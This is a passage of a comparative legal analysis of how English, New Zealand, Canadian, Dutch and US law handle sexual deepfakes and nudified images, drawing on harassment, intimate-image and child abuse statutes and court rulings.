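At the time, England's intimate-image offence still excluded altered pictures. Prosecutors might have tried harassment instead. Woolf had posted each woman's picture on Reddit and then on other sites, which makes two occasions, and the 1997 Act treats acts a person procures from others as his own. But they would have had to prove that this amounted to harassing each woman, although he had sent her nothing, and that a reasonable person would have realised it. Section 127 did not require them to prove either point.

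It did so because the offence is meant to stop people from using a public network to contravene basic standards of public decency, according to a 2019 ruling that the Crown Prosecution Service cites. Whether the women consented is irrelevant to the charge, and the sentence also reflects the offence's focus on public decency rather than the victim. The maximum is six months, and because only magistrates can try the offence, Woolf faced the same ceiling for 15 women as he would have for one.

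Until Parliament repealed it in January 2024, a second limb of section 127 covered messages that the sender knew to be false. A fake image could meet that description, but prosecutors also had to prove that the sender's purpose was to cause annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety. A man who posts on an adult site for other men's enjoyment can plausibly deny that purpose.

Offenders have received far longer sentences where prosecutors could show a campaign. OECD's *UK Soldier Jailed for Deepfake Harassment* (2025) reports that Jonathan Bates, a Royal Air Force veteran, was jailed for five years for making fakes of his former wife and other women and putting them on pornographic sites. Simple harassment carries a maximum of six months, so the charge was probably the serious form of stalking. Brandon Tyler of Essex also received five years, in April 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident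 1013* reports that he made explicit fakes of at least 20 women he knew, one of them aged 16, between March 2023 and May 2024. OECD's *Essex Man Jailed for AI-Generated Deepfake Pornography* (2025) lists his offences as harassment and sharing intimate images. The dedicated sharing offence began on 31 January 2024, so harassment was probably the better charge for the first ten months of his posting.

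Danielle Reece-Greenhalgh, a criminal lawyer, writes in *Deepfakes and the criminal law* that English police and prosecutors had tried harassment, stalking and malicious communications charges for many years, but that the attempts were "only intermittently successful".

### New Zealand and the proof of intent

New Zealand's section 22 does not require repeated conduct, but it demands more proof of intent than most of the other offences. That requirement has mattered little for real photographs since 2022, when Parliament added section 22A, which punishes anyone who posts an intimate recording without consent, whatever the motive. But the definition of an intimate recording covers only recordings of a person who is undressed or engaged in intimate activity in a place where they would expect privacy, or whose body someone has photographed under or through their clothes. A nudified holiday picture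 shows none of these things. In *Legislative gap leaves New Zealand exposed to deepfakes* (Clement, 2024), the technology lawyer Arran Hunt said that only a very adventurous court would stretch the definition to fakes. In 2022, he and others had asked Parliament to include them.

Prosecutors therefore had to rely on section 22 and prove that the offender meant to cause serious distress. Hunt thought that someone who acted for money, sexual gratification or notoriety would face only the Act's civil remedies. Others might say they were joking or had not expected anyone to take the picture seriously.

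New Zealand's first successful deepfake porn prosecution depended on a confession that the victim obtained herself. Summer Murphy was 19 when she received a friend request from an account with her name and a naked picture of her. *NZ makes first deepfake porn prosecution* (Higgins, 2025) reports that someone had altered pictures from her social media accounts, uploaded them to a pornographic site under her real name, and sent them to friends, friends' parents and a former boyfriend. Murphy's father, who works in IT, built a fake website that seemed to offer similar pictures of other women and sent the link to an account that had been sharing hers. The site asked for a mobile number, and the one entered belonged to someone Murphy had known at school, whose romantic interest she had not returned. She phoned him and asked whether he had done it because he felt rejected, and he said yes.

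Police charged him in December 2024, and he pleaded guilty in September 2025. He faced five charges, one for each of four young women and one for Murphy's father, whom the man had depicted by a campfire with his naked daughter on his lap. An intimate-image offence would not normally protect the father, since he was fully dressed in the picture, but an offence based on distress could.

In May 2026 Judge Paul Murray sentenced the man, by then 21, to 24 months' intensive supervision (Higgins, 2026, *First NZ sentencing for creating, sharing deepfake porn images*). The defence had disputed that the offending was sexual, but the judge held that it was (Higgins, 2026, *'Yes, this kind of crime is sexual'*). Murphy said she preferred supervision to jail because the man would get help.

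Police could not have prosecuted without the telephone call. A criminal law should not depend on such evidence, because most victims do not have a father who can build a decoy website, and most offenders would not explain themselves to the person they had injured. The case also did not test the limits of section 22. Carey, Woolf and the New Zealand man all pleaded guilty, so no court had to rule on a serious challenge to the elements of the offences.

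The requirement of actual distress can also defeat a charge. In November 2016 a judge dismissed the first case under section 22, *Police v Iyer*, before the defence had to answer, as Harvey (2017) recounts in *Case Note*. A man had posted real pictures of his estranged wife, and the judge did not think her distress was serious enough. The High Court disagreed and ordered a new trial.

In May 2026 New Zealand's parliament gave an unopposed first reading to a bill that would add "created, synthesised or altered" images to the definition of an intimate recording. Prosecutors would then no longer need to prove intent to harm. The committee's report was due on 19 November, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026).

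### One fake in a group chat

Suppose a man nudifies a colleague's photograph, posts the result once in a WhatsApp group of eight friends to make them laugh, and does nothing more. The colleague is not in the group and never learns of it.

US cyberstalking and the English harassment and stalking offences all require repeated conduct, and he has acted only once, so none of them applies. If his friends pass the picture on, those acts count as his only if he encouraged them. A second picture the following week might make a course of conduct, but the other elements of the offence would still have to be proved.

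It is unclear whether he has targeted the colleague, because the picture is of her but he sent it to his friends. Carey targeted women without writing to them by telling other users how to find them, whereas nothing in this chat leads anyone to the colleague. A court might decide that depicting her was enough. The New Zealand charge over Murphy's father, who was clothed and incidental to the picture, supports that view, but the defendant pleaded guilty, so nobody argued the point.

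Intent is the bigger obstacle. The man wanted to entertain his friends, and he would probably prefer that she did not know. His intent rules out the American and New Zealand offences, and also the English offence of malicious communications, since he did not mean to distress his friends or expect the picture to reach her. Only the 1997 Act would judge him by what he ought to have known.

She cannot suffer distress while she is unaware of the picture. If one of the friends showed it to her a year later, New Zealand's requirement of actual harm would be met, but the charge would still fail because his intent when he posted it would be the same. An American prosecutor does not need to prove actual distress, but would have to argue that a picture kept among eight people could reasonably be expected to cause it.

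Section 127 probably does cover him. The High Court decided in 2021, in a case about a video sent to two WhatsApp groups, that such messages travel over a public network. The picture is likely to count as indecent, he must have known that people could see it that way, and the colleague's ignorance is irrelevant. However, one of the eight friends would have to report him, and the prosecution must begin within three years, even if the woman finds out only after that.

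New Zealand's separate Harassment Act, which Parliament amended in 2015, partly solves the problem of the single post. A single act can now amount to harassment if its effects last for a long time, as when someone puts offensive material about another person online and leaves it there. This would help with a fake on a public website but probably not with one in the group chat, because the material must be somewhere the victim is likely to see it or hear of it.

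### Workplaces and schools

Some harassment rules let victims claim against an employer or a school, which can usually pay, whereas the person who made the fake often cannot. The English 1997 Act allows victims to sue for anxiety and financial loss. Humphreys' *Protection from Harassment Act 1997 (PHA)*, a law firm's guide, notes that employees may choose this route over an employment tribunal, and Hay (2012), in *Legal Q&A*, adds that an employer may be liable for what its staff do. But the conduct must be grave enough to be a crime under the Act and must occur on at least two occasions.

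The harassment test in Britain's Equality Act 2010 is easier to meet. It covers unwanted sexual conduct that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity, so a single serious incident can be enough and the offender's motive need not matter. Employers are liable for harassment in the course of employment unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. These provisions would fit a fake circulated in a work chat well, but would fit one made at home and shared with friends much less well. Neither Humphreys nor Hay discusses a case about a fake, and reported decisions seem to be rare.

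In the United States, a school that receives federal money can be liable when pupils sexually harass each other. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that the victim must show that the school knew of the harassment and was deliberately indifferent to it, and that the harassment was severe, pervasive and objectively offensive. A fake intimate image that spreads through a year group could meet that test if the school ignored complaints. A school that investigates promptly will usually avoid liability, even if the pictures keep circulating.

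New Zealand's 2015 Act lets a school principal act for a pupil who consents. After the approved agency has had a chance to deal with the complaint, the principal can ask the District Court, without paying a filing fee, to order the removal of the material or to make a website reveal to the court who posted it. The court must find actual or likely harm and a serious or repeated breach of the Act's principles, one of which is that a communication should not be indecent or obscene. The poster's intent is only one of several factors, so the court can still order the removal of a fake that could not support a prosecution.

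## Intimate-image laws written for real photographs

Most harassment offences do not cover a man who sends one fake nude of a colleague to eight friends, because he acts once, for their amusement and without her knowledge. Intimate-image offences seem to fit better, since they punish a single act of sharing, the victim need not know about it, and several of them ignore the sender's motive. But legislators wrote these laws for women whose former partners post photographs they once agreed to, and defined the image with such photographs in mind. When software has joined a woman's face to an invented body, a court must decide whether the result is an image of her at all.

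Canadian and Dutch judges, ruling on very similar pictures, have reached opposite conclusions about whether intimate-image laws written for real photographs cover synthetic ones. England's Parliament settled the question against the victim in the text of its statute, and the American federal statute leaves it open.

### Canada's definition

Section 162.1 of Canada's Criminal Code took effect in March 2015. It applies to anyone who knowingly shares an intimate image of a person without that person's consent, or who is reckless about whether the person consented. The maximum sentence is five years. Parliament passed it after the suicides of two girls, Rehtaeh Parsons and Amanda Todd, whose intimate images had spread online.

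The definition is in subsection (2). An intimate image is "a visual recording of a person made by any means", and it must meet three conditions:

- The person is nude, is exposing their genitals or anal region or her breasts, or is engaged in explicit sexual activity.
- At the time of the recording, the circumstances gave rise to a reasonable expectation of privacy.
- The person still has a reasonable expectation of privacy when the accused shares the image.

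A bedroom photograph easily meets all three. It is hard even to say when a nudified picture was recorded, because the camera captured a clothed woman, perhaps on a beach, and the software that made her appear nude months later did not record anything.

Dunn (2024) concluded in *Legal Definitions of Intimate Images in the Age of Sexual Deepfakes* that, on a plain reading, the section covers only authentic images. No court had ruled on this when she wrote, but two have since, and both acquitted.

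### The Halifax case

The fuller of the two judgments is the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia's *R v MSK* (2026). Between November 2023 and February 2024 the accused searched social media for five women who had known him at his Halifax high school, though not as friends, and had graduated in 2018. He put their ordinary pictures through software including the nudify tools Undress and Clothoff.io. He sent one woman fakes of herself and a second victim, sent the second a fake of a third, and sent the fakes of the other two to somebody else.

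In March 2025 he pleaded guilty to criminal harassment, Canada's stalking offence, and to sending an obscene picture, which left the intimate-image charge. The two sides agreed on the facts, called no witnesses and accepted that the pictures showed nudity. Judge Bronwyn Duffy had to decide only whether the women had a reasonable expectation of privacy at the two relevant times, and whether the pictures were visual recordings of a person.

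Duffy examined privacy first, using factors from *R v Jarvis*, a 2019 Supreme Court of Canada ruling about a teacher who had secretly filmed pupils with a pen camera. The man had worked in secret, and the women had not known about the fakes or agreed to them. The pictures showed realistic breasts and genitals under the women's real faces, and a viewer could hardly tell that the bodies were false. Duffy held that someone who posts harmless, clothed pictures on Facebook may reasonably expect that nobody will corrupt them in this way, and that the existence of software that makes it easy does not lower that expectation. She rejected only the argument that he had acted for a sexual purpose, since the agreed facts contained no evidence of it. She concluded that, if the pictures were recordings, the women had a reasonable expectation of privacy both when he made them and when he sent them.

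That reasoning answers the obvious defence that a woman gives up her privacy in a photograph by publishing it. It carries limited weight because Duffy acquitted anyway, so the outcome did not depend on it. The worry also remains under the amended Code. Capital Current's *As debate rages over AI, deepfakes unleash new wave of sexual exploitation* quotes Andrea Slane, a legal scholar at Ontario Tech University, as saying that the Code works best when an image's origin is clear, and that manipulated copies of public pictures are much harder to address.

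On the second question, the prosecution relied on *R v Walsh* (2021), in which Ontario's Court of Appeal held that a FaceTime video call was a visual recording even though nobody had saved it. The appeal judges reasoned that a definition tied to older technology would expose people to new forms of sexual exploitation. The prosecutor argued that the words "by any means" were equally broad and that the fakes were recordings of the women because the women were identifiable in them. The defence answered that FaceTime, like earlier video, shows what a camera picks up, while a nudify tool produces something no camera picked up. Duffy also noted that the Code's definition of child abuse material uses "representation" where section 162.1 uses "recording".

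The prosecution's best evidence was the section's legislative history. In June 2013 a working group of federal, provincial and territorial officials reported to justice ministers on the planned offence. The group wanted the offence to cover only images of real, identifiable people, which would leave out cartoons. But it was considerably worried that altered images would give an accused an easy defence, and it recommended that the offence should not require an unaltered image. The people who prepared the law had therefore thought about fakes, though the group may have been thinking mainly of real nudes that someone had cropped or retouched, since it was worried about defences that an accused might invent. Parliament then passed a text that does not mention alteration.

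Duffy acknowledged all this but found that two considerations outweighed it. One was Bill C-16, then in committee, which would add deepfakes to the definition. She thought Parliament would have no reason to amend the section if it already covered them. The other was fair notice. The prosecutor had pointed out that almost every photograph has some alteration, and asked whether a photoshopped fingernail would turn a real image into a fake. Duffy treated the difficulty of drawing that line as a reason for Parliament to draw it. She wrote that applying the old section to generative AI would "force-feed it into incompatible legislation", and she acquitted him on this count.

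One of her reasons is weaker than it looks. She is right that the abilities of current AI were "the stuff of fancy" in 2015, but fake nudes already existed. People had been using photo editors to paste heads onto other bodies for years, and the 2013 group had discussed altered images. The legal question was therefore old, and Parliament had left it unanswered.

The acquittal did little to reduce the punishment he faced, because criminal harassment carries up to ten years in prison, twice the maximum for the intimate-image offence. But the victims lost a conviction for the specific wrong done to them, along with the court orders that can follow it, which can restrict an offender's use of the internet and make him pay the cost of removing the pictures. The harassment plea was possible only because he had sent fakes to some of the women themselves.

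### The Ontario case

The man in the other case had not done that. A judge in Burlington, Ontario, acquitted him in 2025 (the decision is cited as both *R v Kapoor* and *R v NK*). He had sent pictures of his wife to an unknown man on Snapchat. According to The White Hatter, a Canadian online-safety company, the couple's daughter found them on his phone and told her mother. One was a real photograph of the wife in a bra, taken in their bathroom without her knowledge. In another, someone had put her head on a naked body that was not hers.

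CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife did not commit* reports that neither the real photograph nor the fake met Canada's definition of an intimate image. Justice Brian Puddington found too little nudity in the real photograph. He rejected the fake because the nude body and breasts in it were not the wife's, and he thought Parliament would not have written "the person" and "his or her" if it had meant to include fakes. He called the conduct "morally reprehensible and, frankly, obscene", but NDTV's *Canadian Judge Rules Man Accused Of Sharing Fake Nude Image Of Wife* reports that he declined to stretch the definition to cover the images.

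Both prosecutions failed, but on different parts of the law. In Halifax the defence had conceded nudity, and the case failed on "visual recording". In Burlington it failed on the nudity condition, because the naked body was somebody else's. To persuade a third judge, a prosecutor would have to win both arguments. Neither judgment binds other courts, since both come from trial courts at the lowest level.

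Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, had argued for the opposite result, and the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia sets out his view beside Dunn's. Diab agrees with Dunn that the plain words require an image of the actual person, but he points out that the Supreme Court of Canada has departed from a strict reading of criminal statutes where it would produce arbitrary results or defeat their purpose. He relies on *R v Paré* (1987), in which the accused had killed a boy about two minutes after indecently assaulting him. The Code made a killing first-degree murder if it happened "while committing" an indecent assault, and the Court upheld the murder conviction because the two acts formed one continuous sequence.

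Diab's policy argument is strong. He asks why it should be a crime to share a grainy photograph of a naked woman who is barely recognisable, but not a doctored one that looks equally convincing. A man should not be able to escape liability by doctoring a nude of his partner before he posts it and claiming the body is not hers. But *Paré* supports Diab less than he suggests. The words "while committing" can naturally describe one unbroken event, so the Court was choosing between two available meanings. Diab concedes that the plain meaning of section 162.1 is against him, so he needs a court to go further than the Supreme Court did in that case.

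Canadian civil law varied by province. Dunn lists British Columbia, New Brunswick, Prince Edward Island and Saskatchewan as provinces whose statutes let victims sue over altered images, and *Canada's new proposed law to outlaw explicit deepfakes* (privacylawyer.ca, 2026) also contrasts British Columbia's definition with the criminal one. Nova Scotia's civil statute resembled the Criminal Code, so the Halifax women probably had no claim under it. Even the word "altered" can be too narrow, because it suggests that someone changed an original, and an image generator can produce a nude of a famous singer without any single picture that a court could call the original.

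### The Dutch answer

Article 139h of the Dutch criminal code dates from 2020, so it was still new when a court had to consider whether it covered deepfakes. Its first paragraph criminalises unlawfully making a sexual image of a person. The second criminalises publishing such an image while knowing that publication may harm the person. Neither the text nor the explanatory memorandum mentions deepfakes.

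The case concerned Welmoed Sijtsma, a journalist whose face somebody had put on a performer in a pornographic video. She made a documentary about it and went to the police, who arrested a suspect. On 2 November 2023 the Amsterdam district court convicted him and sentenced him to community service. It held that a deepfake falls within article 139h if a reasonable person cannot, at first sight, distinguish it from a real image.

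Goudsmit Samaritter, Aksay and Oerlemans (2023), in *Strafbaarstelling van seksuele deepfakes*, describe the Amsterdam case as the first prosecution of its kind under the article. But the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2022), which records ministers' written answers to the lower house of parliament, mentions a March 2021 conviction in The Hague for making a sexual deepfake. The Amsterdam ruling may be better described as the one that tested the article.

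The most developed defence of that test comes from Goudsmit Samaritter (2024), in *Deepfake pornografie*. People treat a lifelike image as the person, so someone who sees an acquaintance on television says "I saw you on TV", not "I saw a representation of you". A painting protects its subject because viewers can see that a painter stood between the subject and the canvas. An obvious collage also protects the woman it depicts, because she can say "that is not me" and be believed. She cannot rely on that answer when a fake is convincing, so it matters to her whether the picture looks real, but not how it was made.

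Her second argument is about the purpose of the offence. Interviews with victims suggest that fakes and real images do the same kinds of harm, including isolation, constant fear that the pictures will reappear, and loss of freedom. Both also take away a person's control over who sees them sexually. If the reasons for punishing two acts are the same, she sees no need for two offences, and having one keeps the code shorter. She acknowledges that the research included few victims of fakes, and that it shows the same kind of harm but not that the harm is equally severe.

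These are good reasons for a legislature to punish fakes, but a court also needs a basis for them in the text. The Dutch court had an easier text because *afbeelding*, the word in article 139h, means image or depiction, which includes drawings. The court could still have defined it as a snapshot of reality, as Goudsmit Samaritter acknowledges, but the word does not have to be read that way. "Recording" in the Canadian section does suggest that a device captured a real event. The Canadian definition also includes a condition about privacy "at the time of the recording", which the Dutch article lacks.

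Judicial habit may also have contributed. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 1921 that electricity was a "good" that a thief could steal, and in 2012 it held the same of a virtual amulet in the online game RuneScape. Dutch judges have an established tradition of looking at what a thing does in people's lives more than at how it is made.

The test makes the offence depend on the quality of the fake. One with mismatched skin tones and visible edges falls outside it, even if it humiliates the woman just as much. Dunn raises a harder example, a flawless sexual deepfake that places its victim in outer space. Nobody would believe the scene, but the face and body might look real. Dunn would count it as an intimate image, though a Dutch court that looked at the whole picture might not.

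Goudsmit Samaritter reports that even after the ruling, the police and others still regularly advised victims of fakes to report defamation instead. She objects that this treats appearing in a sexual image as something shameful that a person can be accused of.

### England's express exclusion

No English court needed to consider any of these arguments, because the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 dealt with altered images in detail. Section 33 made it an offence to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of a person who appeared in it and with intent to cause that person distress. An altered photograph still counted as a photograph, for example if a man had changed the colour of his former partner's hair.

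Section 35 then took out the fakes, with the same exclusion that later limited the offence of threatening to disclose such pictures. An altered or combined picture was not private and sexual in any of three situations:

- It contained no photographed image that was itself private and sexual.
- It was private or sexual only because of the alteration or combination.
- The victim appeared as part of the sexual content, or alongside it, only because of the alteration or combination.

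The first two rules excluded nudified photographs, and the third excluded face swaps. The drafters evidently foresaw both kinds of fake two years before the Reddit videos and wrote rules for them. England therefore excluded these images deliberately, whereas Canada at most overlooked them.

The requirement of intended distress further narrowed the reach of English law, including over real photographs. The Dutch government's 2018 bill had a similar requirement, which Goudsmit Samaritter calls an almost literal copy of the English text. She notes that such a motive is often absent and nearly impossible to prove. The final Dutch version requires only that the accused knew publication might be harmful. She doubts that even this adds much, since everybody knows that it might be.

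### The American right to sue

The American federal provision, section 6851 of Title 15 of the US Code, is civil. Since October 2022, it has allowed a person to sue someone who discloses their "intimate visual depiction" knowing that the person did not consent, or recklessly disregarding whether they did. The claimant can choose fixed damages of $150,000 instead of proving their loss, and can ask the court to order the defendant to stop.

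The definition covers a picture that depicts the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or adult female nipple "of an identifiable individual", meaning someone "whose body appears in whole or in part" in the picture and whom a viewer could identify by face, likeness or another feature.

Both sides can find support in those words. The victim of a nudify tool can argue that she is an identifiable individual because her face is part of her body and appears in the picture. She can also argue that "depict" is broader than "record", and that a picture can depict something that never existed. The defendant can reply that the nipple must be hers, and that the one in the picture belongs to nobody. He can also point to a clause about depictions produced while the individual was in a public place, which implies that she was present at the scene depicted. Because the claim is civil, a court would have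 less reason than the Canadian judges to read the words narrowly.

In February 2024 a pupil at Westfield High School in New Jersey sued a classmate in federal court under section 6851, alleging that he had run her Instagram picture through ClothOff, one of the tools in the Halifax case, and shared the fake nude with others. She asked for $150,000 for each disclosure. The suit did not settle whether section 6851 covers altered images, which the Congressional Research Service still considered an open question in 2025. As a minor she could also draw on the law of child abuse material, whose text is much more favourable to such a claim. An adult would have had to rely more heavily on the uncertain argument that section 6851 applies.

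### Reform bills as evidence for the defence

Both Canadian judges drew support from proposals to change the law. Puddington relied on the Online Harms Act bill, which lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in 2025. Its definition of intimate content included pictures that falsely but convincingly show a person nude, and he took this as at least a partial acknowledgment that the Criminal Code did not cover them. The inference is weak because, as Duffy observed, the bill would not have amended section 162.1. It set out the content that social media companies would have to deal with, and a government might want a new definition for that purpose whatever the Code said.

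Bill C-16 was better evidence of a gap, because it rewrote the disputed definition and members of Parliament said in debate that the gap existed. The prosecutor admitted that the bill did not help him, but argued that Parliament can clarify a law that already covers something, and that courts need not treat every clarification as a concession that the old law fell short.

Canadian legislation gives him some support. Section 45 of the federal Interpretation Act provides that an amendment is not in itself a declaration of what the law was before. If that is true of an amendment Parliament has passed, a bill still in committee should prove even less. Duffy's reasons do not discuss the section. The section does not stop a judge from considering the debates, but the members who spoke in January 2026 were describing a text that a different Parliament had approved in 2014, and they were trying to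 win support for replacing it.

A defendant in the United States could make the same argument, citing the DEFIANCE bill as proof that section 6851 does not yet cover digital forgeries. The Senate passed the bill in 2024 to add them to the section. The Supreme Court warned in 1960 that the views of a later Congress are a "hazardous basis" for inferring what an earlier one intended, so an American judge might give the argument less weight than Duffy did.

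In the Netherlands the government's statements favoured the prosecution. Ministers told parliament in November 2022 that article 139h covered making a sexual deepfake and could cover publishing or possessing one. A later policy letter, published in the government's Officiële bekendmakingen, said that the ban on publishing sexual images without consent included deepfakes. The government saw no need to amend the code, so a Dutch defendant had no bill to cite as evidence that the existing law left deepfakes out. But a minister's opinion in 2022 is no better evidence of what Dutch legislators meant in 2020 than a Canadian member's speech is of what Canadian legislators meant in 2014, and it is hard to defend using one and not the other.

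Governments that want to help victims face an awkward choice. If they say the law has a gap, they give the defence an argument in every case about earlier acts, which a new offence cannot cover. If they say the law is adequate, they risk acquittals and delay. In Canada the reasoning became nearly circular. Puddington relied on a bill. Justice minister Sean Fraser told members of Parliament that a couple of court decisions showed the need for a change, according to openparliament.ca. Duffy relied on the bill that made the change, which took effect in July 2026.

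The bills probably did not decide either case. Puddington relied mainly on the wording, and Duffy treated fair notice as a separate concern that would have remained without Bill C-16. A pending bill could matter more in a closer case, such as one under section 6851.

### One holiday photograph under four texts

Suppose a woman posts a picture of herself in a swimsuit on a beach. A colleague uses a nudify tool to turn it into a realistic nude, which he shares once with eight friends. The table applies each law to these facts, using its text from before any dedicated statute on synthetic intimate imagery.

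| Text | Words that matter most | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, section 162.1 | "visual recording of a person" | Not covered, on two trial rulings |
| Netherlands, article 139h | sexual image of a person | Covered if it looks real at first sight |
| England, sections 33 and 35 | private or sexual only because of the alteration | Not covered |
| United States, section 6851 | nipple or genitals "of an identifiable individual" | Unsettled, and only a right to sue |

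In Canada, the man's conduct meets every element of the offence except the one concerning the image itself. He shared it knowingly, he knew that the woman had not agreed, and his wish to be funny is no defence. Judge Duffy's reasoning on privacy would also answer the objection that she had posted the original photograph herself. He escapes conviction because the software recorded nothing and the body shown is not hers.

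In the Netherlands, making a nonconsensual synthetic intimate image is an offence even if the maker never sends it to anyone. A prosecution therefore doesn't depend on whether sending it to a few friends counts as publication. The maker's best defence is that the image is unconvincing.

An English court would have acquitted him for two independent reasons. The offence excluded pictures that became sexual only through alteration, as this one had, and it required an intent to distress her, which he lacked. Removing the exclusion but keeping the intent requirement would still not have made him guilty.

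An American woman depicted in a synthetic intimate image must learn that it exists, find a lawyer, and persuade a judge that the statute covers fabricated nudity. The number of recipients would not matter, because transferring the image to anyone counts as disclosure.

If the picture is instead a real nude that he took through a changing-room door, and he claims that it is AI-made, the Canadian reading requires the prosecution to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it is genuine. The woman may have to testify that the body in the picture is hers. English prosecutors had the same burden, since the image had to consist in fact of something photographed. The claim becomes easier to believe as AI tools improve. The Canadian working group worried about this easy defence in 2013, and it can now protect people who share real photographs. In Amsterdam the claim would not help him, because the same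 article covers convincing fakes and real photographs.

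## Child abuse and obscenity law

If the woman in the beach photograph had been sixteen, most of the obstacles to prosecution under the intimate-image offences would not have applied. In England the man would have committed a serious crime as soon as the software produced the picture, even if he never sent it to anyone. The prosecutor would not have needed to prove that he wanted to distress her, and her consent would have been no defence.

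Legislators faced the problem of fakes much earlier in this field. By the mid-1990s people could use a home computer to paste a child's face onto an adult's body, and in 1994 Parliament amended the Protection of Children Act to cover a "pseudo-photograph", an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. An image that gives the overall impression of a child is covered even if some of the body is plainly an adult's. Parliament excluded fakes of adults from the intimate-image offence 21 years after that amendment.

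The English definition of a pseudo-photograph depends on appearance. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the High Court quashed a conviction over a girl's face taped to a picture of an adult body, because it was obviously two pictures. The court thought a photocopy of it might have counted. AI tools can combine images without a visible join. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for offences that included using software with AI functions to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images for paying customers.

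### "Representation" and "recording" in Canada

The adult offence in Canada's Criminal Code required a "visual recording", and the Halifax judge acquitted because she did not think an AI-generated nude was one. That question does not arise under section 163.1, which defines child pornography to include any "visual representation", because a picture can represent something that never happened. Section 163.1 also covers people "depicted as" being under 18, and has no condition about privacy at the time of recording. Dunn and Diab disagree about the adult offence but agree that section 163.1 covers deepfakes. If the Halifax man had chosen girls still at the school, a prosecutor could have charged him under it.

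The Provincial Court of Nova Scotia cites two cases as confirmation that the definition covers deepfakes, *R c Larouche* (2023) from Quebec and *R v Legault* (2024) from British Columbia. Both are sentencing decisions after guilty pleas, so neither judge heard a defence lawyer argue otherwise.

The Cour du Québec's *R. c. Larouche* (2023) concerned Steven Larouche, a 61-year-old retired boilermaker from Sherbrooke who had more than 545,000 child abuse files and had used face-swapping software to make over 86,000 more. Most of the 86,000 came from making seven videos, because the software breaks a video into 15 to 30 still pictures per second. Even so, the work took skill and a great deal of time, since the program needed between 3,000 and 8,000 pictures of one face.

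The prosecutor sought six years for the deepfakes alone, to deter others from using the technology. The defence proposed 20 months, arguing that no child had suffered new abuse. Judge Benoit Gagnon imposed 42 months. He held that the method of production did not change the nature of the crime, and that the deepfakes had again violated the children's image and sexual integrity. But he refused to make an example of Larouche, partly because there was no evidence that Larouche had shared the fakes or meant to. The other counts brought the total to eight years, according to *R v Larouche*, a notice from SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service.

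Larouche's plea offers little guidance on a nudified school photograph, because he worked with footage of real abuse, which was already illegal. Cases from before AI are better evidence. A list in a presentation by Dunn includes five Canadian cases, decided between 2010 and 2019, about child abuse images made with Photoshop. By the time face-swapping software appeared, Canadian courts were used to treating manipulated pictures of children as child abuse material.

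The police had more trouble than the court. They found the deepfakes by chance, when investigators who knew a series of photographs noticed something odd in the images' grain. Police normally detect known files by their digital fingerprint, a code that is computed from a file's contents and changes if anyone alters the file even slightly. All 86,000 files had new fingerprints. Judge Gagnon thought this would soon make the existing detection tools obsolete.

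### The American definition

United States federal law has covered morphed images since 1996. Section 2256(8)(C) of Title 18 defines child pornography to include a picture made or altered so that "an identifiable minor" appears to take part in sexually explicit conduct. The minor must be recognisable as an actual person, by face or by another feature such as a birthmark, but the prosecutor need not prove who it is. The definition still applies if the person has since grown up, provided the maker used a picture of them as a minor.

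The federal child abuse statute clearly covers a pornographic video with an identifiable minor's face swapped in. A nudified photograph is a harder case, because "sexually explicit conduct" means sexual acts or a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. A fake that shows a fifteen-year-old naked only from the waist up does not meet that definition. A full-length nude in an ordinary standing pose might not either, since courts look for features such as a sexual pose or a focus on the genitals. Nudify tools used on class photographs tend to produce such pictures, so the statute's application to the school cases was less certain than its wording on identifiable minors suggests.

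Barrett's legal guide *Is Deepfake Pornography Illegal?*, last updated in February 2025, reports that many state definitions of child abuse material covered altered images of identifiable minors. For adults in states without a dedicated statute, it lists only harassment, stalking and invasion of privacy as legal options. But even for minors, Jason's law review article *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (2025) notes, some states still banned only images involving the physical abuse of a child. In those states, a minor in a morphed image had no more protection than an adult. Where the law did protect minors, one young victim could determine how serious a case was. Patrick Carey, for example, had to register as a sex offender in New York because of a single image of an underage girl.

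### Morphed images and the First Amendment

American defendants can also argue that the Constitution protects the picture as speech. The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that states may ban the distribution of child pornography even when it is not obscene. Its reasons included the harm to the children used to make it, the continuing injury as the record circulates, and the motive the market creates for the abuse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court allowed states to ban private possession as well.

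Both cases concerned real children. In 1996 Congress also banned pictures that merely appear to show a minor. The Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because a picture made without any child records no crime and creates no victim. Nobody had challenged the separate provision on morphed images, so the Court did not rule on it and said only that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to those in *Ferber*.

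Four federal appeals courts have since dealt with morphed images that put children's faces on adult bodies or altered innocent pictures of them.

| Ruling | What happened | Protected speech? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second Circuit, *Hotaling* (2011) | A man possessed pictures of girls' faces on adult bodies | No | Conviction upheld |
| Sixth Circuit, *Doe v. Boland* (2012) | A lawyer altered stock photographs of two girls to use as courtroom exhibits | No | $300,000 in damages upheld |
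| Eighth Circuit, *Anderson* (2014) | A man sent his half-sister a fake of herself | Yes, but the ban was justified | Conviction upheld |
| Fifth Circuit, *Mecham* (2020) | A man possessed fakes of his granddaughters | No | Conviction upheld, sentence reconsidered |

The Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr* (2020) sets out the disagreement most fully. Mecham took his computer in for repair, and the technician found thousands of pictures of naked adults with children's faces. He admitted using the faces of his four granddaughters, the youngest of whom was four years old. His daughter had stopped him from seeing the children, and he wanted to get back at the family. He had emailed some of the videos to the oldest girl, but he was charged only with possession.

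Mecham argued that child pornography loses constitutional protection only when it records the abuse of a real child. He relied on *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, in which the Supreme Court explained *Ferber* by the close link between the market for child pornography and the underlying abuse. The Fifth Circuit accepted that there were reasoned arguments on both sides but rejected his. The Supreme Court's child pornography decisions had also relied on the harm to a child's reputation and emotions, which a convincing fake can cause too, and the judges did not think one paragraph in *Stevens* had overruled those decisions. They did send the case back over his 97-month sentence, because the trial judge had increased it for sadistic content and no child had taken part in the acts shown.

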